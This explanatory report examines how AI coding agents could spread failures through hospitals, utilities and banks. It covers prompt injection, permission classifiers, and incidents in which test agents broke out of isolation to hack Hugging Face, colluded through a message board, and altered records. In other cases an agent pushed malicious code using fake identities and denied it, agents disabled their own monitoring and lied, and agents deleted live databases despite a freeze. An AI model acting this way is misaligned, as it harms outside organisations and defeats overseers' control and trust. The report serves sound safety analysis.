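# How autonomous AI coding agents could spread failure through hospitals, utilities and banks

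## What coding agents can reach and how one failure becomes many

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps, with little or no human approval along the way. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent reads the existing code, changes it, runs it and corrects what fails. Widely used examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Programmers use these tools to maintain software, some of which runs critical infrastructure. These are services whose loss would endanger life or the economy, such as hospitals, power, water and payments.

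An agent that wrecks one company's server causes a local problem. The larger worry is a cascade, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others. Whether a single agent can start a cascade depends mostly on what it can reach and who relies on the software it changes.

### A working session and its credentials

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the person wrote a prompt and the agent took around ten actions, such as reading files, editing code or running commands, and occasionally more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who asks for a repair may therefore never look closely at most of the commands the agent ran to make it.

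Coding agents also deploy, configure and monitor software. This work brings them closest to live systems, and its share of sessions rose from 14% to 21% over those seven months. The figures exclude runs with no person at the keyboard, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

To do any of this, an agent needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove the right to use a system. It usually uses the credentials of the programmer running it. An agent on a programmer's laptop can generally do whatever the programmer's account can do, which nearly always includes changing the company's code and often includes querying a database or starting and stopping rented servers. Some sessions also have a token for publishing packages, the reusable pieces of software that other programs download and build on. Agents sometimes start without all the access they need. Anthropic's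 *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 12% of the times Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access.

A coding agent that borrows a user's access rights can reach far beyond its task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the whole account, and an automated check blocked the command.

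### From a code change to a hospital ward

Most companies keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every change and who made it. A programmer or an agent works on a copy, then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the main version. Anthropic's *Claude Code for Enterprise* advertises an agent that writes the code, creates the tests and opens the pull request. A colleague or another program reviews the proposal. After the merge, an automated pipeline assembles the program, downloads the packages it relies on and runs the tests. If they pass, the pipeline signs the result, so that customers' machines can check where it came from, and delivers it to live systems, all at once or to a small group first.

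The pipeline's own credentials may matter more than the agent's. An agent with no password for any live system can still change thousands of them, because the pipeline will build, sign and deliver whatever gets merged. The signature proves that an update came from the supplier, not that it works. Tests do check whether it works, but if one agent wrote both the code and the tests, both can contain the same wrong assumption.

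A hypothetical supplier sells scheduling software that 200 hospitals use to book operating theatres, beds and staff. Its coding agent can merge small changes once the automated tests pass, and can start a release. The hospitals' servers install new releases overnight without anyone at the hospitals checking them first.

One afternoon a programmer asks the agent to fix a display fault in the operating theatre calendar. The agent edits four files, and one of the edits changes how the software stores the dates of operations. The tests use only new bookings, so they pass. By three in the morning all 200 hospitals have the update, and at seven the theatre lists come up blank because the new version cannot read the old bookings. The hospitals' own computers still work, but ward nurses do not know which patients should be fasting, porters do not know whom to collect, and the bed manager cannot tell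 which beds will become free. Staff rebuild the day's list by telephone and on paper. Routine operations are delayed, patients who would have gone home that evening stay another night, and the emergency department has no free beds to send its patients to.

Several safeguards could have prevented or limited the failure. A reviewer who knew the booking system might have spotted the date change. If the supplier had released the change to five hospitals first and waited a day, the other 195 would have avoided the disruption. A hospital that prints the next day's list every evening might lose only an hour or two.

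### Who uses coding agents

The best figures for programmers in general come from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a company that makes programming tools. Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Claude Code alone had reached 39%, up from 18% in January, so a large part of the world's programming now runs through one product. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), based on the same survey, reports that developers estimated agents wrote about 47% of their code outright on average, and that around 22% of developers left more than four fifths of their code to agents. These self-reports are rough. JetBrains calculated the averages from the midpoints of answer ranges, so the shares for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code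 add up to 112%.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives a lower number. Of the 1,100 people who answered its survey in late April, 37% used agents daily, up from 14% a year earlier. The sample included executives, students and academic researchers as well as programmers, which probably explains much of why the number is lower.

Coding agents also appear to be common in public code. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon, Degueule and colleagues estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, used them. By June, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents "already ubiquitous" in its sample of newly created projects. Much of the code that runs banks and hospitals is old, so the findings for new projects are a poor guide to how widely agents are used on it.

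The evidence is thinner for the essential services themselves. Stack Overflow reports daily agent use of 55% in fintech, 36% in healthcare, 31% in banking and 17% in energy, but its 1,100 respondents are spread over at least thirteen industries, and the figures cover agents used for any kind of work, not just coding.

Banks have disclosed the most about their use of AI coding tools. Business Quarter's *Barclays pushes Claude deeper into banking operations* (2026) reports that Barclays expects Claude Code to reach half of its developers by the end of 2026 and is also using Claude to modernise old systems. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit, as PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* reported in November. According to the same article, Goldman Sachs had encouraged bankers and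 traders to build their own applications but now restricts the tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. Among finance chiefs at firms using or piloting AI agents, 43% told PYMNTS they would grant agents moderate system access with human approval, and none would grant full access.

Hospitals buy most of their software, so the coding agent most likely to affect a ward is one used by a supplier, and the hospital may not know it exists. A supplier's choices can quickly affect many hospitals. More than 85% of the customers of Epic, a leading American seller of electronic health records, use its AI features in some capacity, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. These features, which do things like drafting clinical notes, are not coding agents, but a faulty update to them would reach the same hospitals.

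Utilities are adopting AI more slowly. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, cited in Power Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*, 42% were still in the exploratory or early stages of using any AI. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* describes how Duke Energy, a large American utility, uses AI agents to prepare data and run analyses for studies of new grid connections, while its engineers make the final decisions. This is planning work, not work on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. New York has nonetheless audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

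### How often agents act without approval

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each action, but many users turned that off. In Anthropic's February data, newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic reported that by the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and users approved 97% of the prompts they did see.

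In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its individual and small-team plans. In this mode, a separate program called a classifier checks each action in the user's place and sorts it as acceptable or risky. Large corporate customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

Having a classifier check commands instead of a person may improve oversight. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts. Anthropic sells the product, and people in a test environment have less reason to be careful than people working on their own systems, but the gap is very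 wide. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode beats constant confirmation but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that still get through. Human lapses are scattered, but every customer runs the same classifier, so a command it misses at one company will probably get past it at others.

Other figures are more reassuring. In Stack Overflow's survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved system changes. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million individual agent actions from customers who build on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. Anthropic still recommends that a person review what the agent does when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

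### How an agent starts trouble

An agent can overstep by itself, pursuing a goal or using means that the people responsible for the system did not want. This is called misalignment. At Anthropic, for instance, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude Code tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it. At the scheduling supplier, an agent told to get a late release out might switch off the test delaying it.

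An attacker can also take over the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The supplier's agent reads support messages from 200 hospitals, and any of them could contain such instructions. Willison worries more about such attacks than about accidental damage.

The agent can also simply make a mistake, as in the case of the blank theatre lists. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026), the journalist Beatrice Nolan recounts how Claude Code erased an engineer's live website and its database. A set-up error on a new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates.

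How hard a failure is to stop depends on its cause. A mistaken edit doesn't change while engineers look for it, but an attacker watches the defenders and adapts, and a misaligned agent may try another route when a check blocks it.

### How one failure becomes many

Failure spreads by contagion when each compromised system is used to compromise more. The classic example is a worm, a program that copies itself between machines without human help. Many worms and intruders carry ransomware, malicious software that encrypts data so that attackers can demand payment for its return. Suppose an attacker reaches one hospital through the scheduling supplier, finds stored passwords there, and uses them to enter a laboratory and then a second hospital. An outbreak like this dies out if its reproduction number, the average number of new infections each infection causes, stays below one. Defenders lower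 that number by repairing the flaw the attacker uses, cancelling stolen credentials, and segmenting networks, which means dividing them so that access to one part does not give access to the rest.

The hospitals with blank theatre lists suffered a shared-component failure: they all relied on the same faulty product, update or provider. Segmentation would not have helped, because the failure did not spread from one hospital to another. A defective update from the security company CrowdStrike caused the same kind of failure in Windows computers around the world in July 2024. The useful remedies are releasing changes to a few customers first, being able to restore the previous version quickly, and having some customers on a different product.

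In a dependency failure, a healthy system stops because a service it needs has stopped. For example, when scheduling software fails at one hospital, ambulances are diverted to another that never bought the software, and the second hospital fills up. Engineers at the second hospital have no infection to remove and no update to reverse. Spare capacity, paper procedures and a second source for the stopped service all help in this kind of failure.

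One event can spread failure in all these ways. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. In such an attack, a hijacked agent could insert a worm into the scheduling update, which all 200 hospitals would receive as a shared component. The worm would then spread by contagion to organisations that never dealt with the supplier. Others would stop working because they depend on services those organisations provide.

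The remedies can also work against each other. Installing updates within hours helps protect a hospital against worms but exposes it to bad updates, which are safer to receive a few days late. Automatic fallbacks that work for one company can also fail when everyone uses them at once. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a column on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, illustrates this with a fictional disaster in 2028 that begins with a minor bug at one internet provider. Companies' AI agents respond by renting servers from other cloud firms, whose own agents mistake the rush for an attack and shut customers out. Businesses then fall back on servers in their own buildings, and the extra demand for electricity leads the power utilities' agents to impose blackouts.

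## Agents that attacked outside systems without being told to

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got round the isolation that should have kept them offline and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Later that month, another AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Nobody had asked for either attack. The agents were taking tests of hacking skill, and they attacked outsiders because they reasoned that it would help them pass. Agents in both incidents also altered records of what they had done. These are the best-documented cases of misaligned agents attacking real systems.

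### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke in belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

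Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI reported in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, though that doesn't prove they have no solution. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. ExploitGym estimates that roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken with the specified flaw.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But agents stuck on hopeless tasks noticed traces of other agents on a shared service for downloading packages, and on 8 July one of them posted a request for ideas there. Others found it and replied. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya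 Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked.

The transcripts show that within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task. They did not submit their answers because they expected an automated scorer to read their working and disqualify them for not using the specified flaw. To find a way to fool the scorer, they went to Hugging Face, hoping for records of other test runs that would show how it worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a simpler motive, theft of the test's solutions, but the company's staff were working from logs of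 the agents' actions.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Roughly 700 agents took part. Of the 533 active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They joined because they had read about the attack, not because anything had infected them.

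OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and had gone from a foothold on one of them to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The agents copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They opened little customer data. Hugging Face's summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

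The risk of wider spread was greatest on 13 July, when agents altered one of Hugging Face's private repositories and opened a draft pull request there. Other organisations download and trust software and models from Hugging Face, so a malicious release could have reached them. The agents' change never reached a release, and the company checked its published packages and found them clean, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

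### Nine days to identify the attacker

OpenAI had received warnings. Agents in training began leaving one another notes on the package service in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent doing this and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service in the same way, and the on-call team let the run continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the service out, and the next day engineers found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had allowed this and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Within a day or so, agents had found another way out.

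Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through AI-assisted monitoring. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, activity inside OpenAI's own network raised the alarm there. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials, and the companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

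Defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

Schneier asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, an experiment that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. One difference is that a worm keeps running on every machine it has reached, whereas these agents depended on models that OpenAI was running, and the attack faded when their runs stopped. On 19 July, however, agents using a different OpenAI model found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

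### Malicious code for a public project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times on two simulated company networks, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these runs went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model sold for security work, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

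Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. These rates may not be comparable, because AISI has not shown that the two models worked under matching conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions.

That agent had searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The project's name matched a keyword from the exercise by chance. The agent planned to get malicious code into the project's software, wait for an automatic update to carry it into the simulated network, and take over a machine there. The software had no connection with the exercise, so the plan could not have worked, but the agent pursued it for 34 hours. It submitted the code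 and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to accept it.

This attempt is more relevant to how failures spread than the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents had to work their way from server to server. A single accepted change would have compromised everyone developing the project, and later everyone who downloaded its installers. If the hospital scheduling supplier had built its product on that project, the supplier's next release could have carried the malicious code to 200 hospitals. The agent was targeting one machine in a simulated network, so any harm to the hospitals would have been accidental.

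The agent also tried prompt injection on other people's AI coding tools. In a separate run, another Mythos 5 agent left an account's login details publicly accessible, and later agents found and used them. AISI had started these agents separately and had not told them to cooperate.

People stopped the attack on the project. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, swapped in a new version, and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer still rejected the change. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

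AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* argues that this incident is in some ways less concerning than OpenAI's, partly because AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose and caught them sooner. That is a fair comparison of the two organisations' controls, but the model's behaviour is less reassuring, because it deceived a stranger using ordinary internet access of the kind many coding agents have.

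### Replaying the attack

In October AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. AISI (2026) looked at how much alignment failures, as opposed to security failures, had contributed. According to the Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

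The edit did not make Mythos 5 attack less often. When researchers asked, the model often agreed that attacking would do harm, but it still attacked when they let it continue. In its reasoning, it justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one, though simple confusion should produce errors in both directions. AISI describes the pattern as motivated reasoning.

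Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same nine runs. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so 83% is not the chance of an attack from a fresh start. In AISI's original tests, about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs included any unsanctioned action. But the models behaved very differently in the same situation, so the situation alone cannot explain the attack.

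Newer models behaved better in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains this. The cause matters because better training should carry over to live work, while a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may not do so when working at a bank.

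### Other cases the companies have disclosed

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The incident closest to an essential service was in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

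In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the first search had missed. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, according to DHInsights. This shows that an agent's supply-chain attack can reach machines outside a test. Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company.

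### Persistence or disregard for harm

One explanation for the attacks is that persistent agents were given poorly specified tasks. Tris Simondsen, a reader commenting under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), wrote that such agents are "ruthlessly optimizing the math we gave them inside an underspecified environment" rather than going rogue.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. At OpenAI, agents were more likely to join the message board the harder their task was and the longer they could work on it. In some runs at AISI, faulty instructions led agents to conclude that they could solve the exercise only by going beyond it.

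OpenAI also found that it had been rewarding this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, using a page that had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned its reward. Such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

Badly set tasks do not explain all of these attacks. Some of AISI's agents attacked outsiders even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. A badly set task also explains only why an agent looks for another route, not why it takes one it knows is wrong. At OpenAI, Cotra and the other two investigators found that agents recognised the Hugging Face attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they expected the research into cheating to be useful to them all, and because they were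 inclined to help their "peers". Some gave up their own chances of passing to gather information for the group.

The reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quoted and paraphrased in August shows that many of the agents considered what they were doing to be cheating. Forlini (2026) had suggested in the press in July, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that they might not have. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach makes a sceptical argument that holds up better, which is that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and that people should separate what the models did from what the systems around them allowed. OpenAI's decision to let the June run continue shows that its systems allowed a great deal.

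METR and Redwood did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that its analysis often took the agents' point of view, so their account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the agents were more indifferent than hostile. They were trying to pass their tests, and harm to outsiders carried too little weight to stop them. That is still misalignment, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

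### The objection that safeguards were off

The companies' main defence is that the agents involved were not the products their customers use. OpenAI and AISI had both switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do. Liu and Gold (2026), in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, reported that Anthropic spoke of "deliberately permissive conditions" after the AISI incident.

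In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the standard instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding agent, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Codex's optional automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

These results are encouraging for companies that use Codex as OpenAI supplies it. But they come from OpenAI, and a hundredfold drop matters less when very large numbers of agents are running, since the message board at the centre of the Hugging Face attack began with a note from just one agent.

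The usual reply is that removing a filter is not the same as asking for an attack. The agents were told to hack, but only specified targets. AISI neither told its agents to deceive anyone nor told them not to. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* notes that the agents were being tested on attack, but also that Anthropic's document on Claude's values says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". The filters were separate from the model, so removing them showed AISI what the model's own training would and wouldn't prevent.

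The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. In the first incident in OpenAI's account, on 8 May, an agent's training task was to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. The agent tried to break into the package service to reach the internet, but failed. A few days later, another agent needed a protein database it could not reach, and left a note asking whether any other agent had it.

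Coding agents often meet obstacles like these, such as a missing password, a test that cannot pass or a moved file, and they usually handle them acceptably. Claude Code, for example, sometimes stops to ask for access it lacks, which is what a supplier's managers would want. The incidents raise the question of how often an agent with a deadline and broad access would look for a way round the obstacle instead. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that all five leading models AISI examined in its hacking tests tried to cheat, in 8% to 14% of runs. Those tests are only a rough guide, and nobody has published a comparable figure for ordinary programming at a hospital supplier or a bank.

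### Damage without intent

None of these agents set out to disable a service that people relied on. At Hugging Face, the agents showed some restraint, or at least caution. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud systems ran in a mode that only simulates the result. He thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But an intruder can also use simulated commands to learn what it has permission to do, so they are weak evidence of concern for Hugging Face. Still, the agents apparently could have tried to delete parts of the company's infrastructure and did not.

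The agents did cause an outage, though. On 4 July, the volume of their requests brought down the package service at OpenAI, which did not help them. Cleaning up was also disruptive. Hugging Face rebuilt the servers the agents had entered and replaced its credentials, while OpenAI began rebuilding an entire group of servers and its database and storage. A hospital that found a similar intruder in its patient records system would probably have to take the system offline to do the same work, and wards would lose access during that time even if the agent had deleted nothing.

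## Agents that break or weaken systems by mistake

Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised that they were cheating. A coding agent can also do damage by mistake, while trying to do what its user wants. Some mistakes cause an outage at once, while others leave a weakness in the code that does no harm until an attacker finds it.

### How a helpful agent causes an outage

Suppose the hospital scheduling supplier asks its agent to free up storage by deleting old test copies of the booking database. The agent finds a database with "copy" in its name. During a repair last year, engineers moved the live bookings into that copy and never renamed it. The agent has permission to delete it and does so within a second or two, before anyone reads the log. An engineer could make the same mistake, but might remember the repair and would probably work slowly enough for a colleague to object.

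An agent can also cause damage when it judges one system correctly but misses the others that rely on it. Futurism describes a case from Sayali Patil, a network engineer, in which an agent restarts a slow server while three other services are handling a rush of traffic through it. The restart does far more damage than the slowness did.

Backups largely determine whether a mistake like this is a nuisance or a disaster. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer whose website Claude Code erased, got his data back with help from Amazon's support staff. He later wrote that he had relied on the agent too much, Nolan reports. By letting it both make and carry out the changes, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

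### The Replit deletion

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying the platform. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing in the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

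When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. This is consistent with the agent misreading the system's state, but a model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. According to his posts, which LatestLY reprinted, he tried and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

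Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its recovery tools and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These changes were sensible. The agent still had access to the live database during the freeze, so the freeze had evidently depended on the agent obeying it.

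### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon has disputed nearly every account of AI's part in its outages. Its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. In mid-December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to view their costs was down for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would.

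Amazon confirmed the outage to Reuters but blamed the engineer, who had broader permissions than expected. In a public statement, Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change, and that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving AI.

Amazon is right that Kiro could not have deleted anything without the permissions it had, but those permissions don't explain why it chose deletion as the repair. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would guard against bad choices as well as excessive permissions.

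In the second case, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. During the worst one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). More than 22,000 people reported problems to an outage-tracking site, and Amazon blamed a software deployment (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*).

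Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal Amazon briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the note, reported that the reference to AI had been removed before engineers met to discuss the outages.

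Amazon replied that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user's error spread too far. The company also denied that it now required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes.

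Amazon has the best evidence about what happened, but it also sells AI coding tools. The briefing note is awkward for the company, though it is a draft that lists contributing factors and does not establish the cause. It is still unclear how much AI contributed. Even by Amazon's account, a person passed the AI tool's mistake on to the live system. Human approval helps only if the person already knows the right answer or checks what the tool said.

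### How often AI-written code is insecure

People usually notice an outage within minutes, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. A hospital website might pass ordinary tests because it shows patients their own appointments correctly, yet also show those appointments to a stranger who sends the right request.

Measured rates of insecure AI-generated code range from about 12% to well over half, depending mostly on what researchers chose to test. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports the low figure, which comes from Schreiber and Tippe's scan of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public GitHub projects. They found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files. Of these figures, this one is the closest to everyday programming, but many files do nothing that affects security, and scanners miss some kinds of flaw.

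Tests that focus on risky code give much higher rates. BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, has models write the server side of web applications and then attacks the results. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that otherwise worked. In *Broken by Default* (2026), seven mostly older models each answered 500 prompts, and between 48% and 62% of their answers were vulnerable.

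Newer agents still often write insecure code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project. They then asked six leading agents to rewrite the missing code from a description that did not mention security. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but it was both working and secure in only 16% to 25%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from SecureVibeBench, where the best agent wrote working, secure code in 23.8% of 105 tasks.

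Wu and colleagues built every task around a place where somebody had already made a mistake, and they favoured difficult cases, so their results do not show that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. They also did not test human programmers on the same tasks.

When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, three of four models improved by roughly 16 to 22 percentage points, and the best reached 46%. Even with this reminder, the agents almost never prevented flaws that came from revealing too much information. Like good programmers, agents often add routine protections, such as checking that data fits the space set aside for it. However, deciding that hospital porters may see a patient's ward but not the diagnosis requires knowing how people will use the software, which the agent may be unable to learn from the code.

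### More code and thinner review

Results look more reassuring at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly over that time, and developers were not unusually likely to open a bug fix soon after one of their AI-written changes was merged.

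This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It reveals little about security, because developers revert changes that visibly break something, and an insecure change may work perfectly. He and colleagues also warn that reverts miss defects and incidents. Because output doubled, a steady share of bad changes also means more of them in total.

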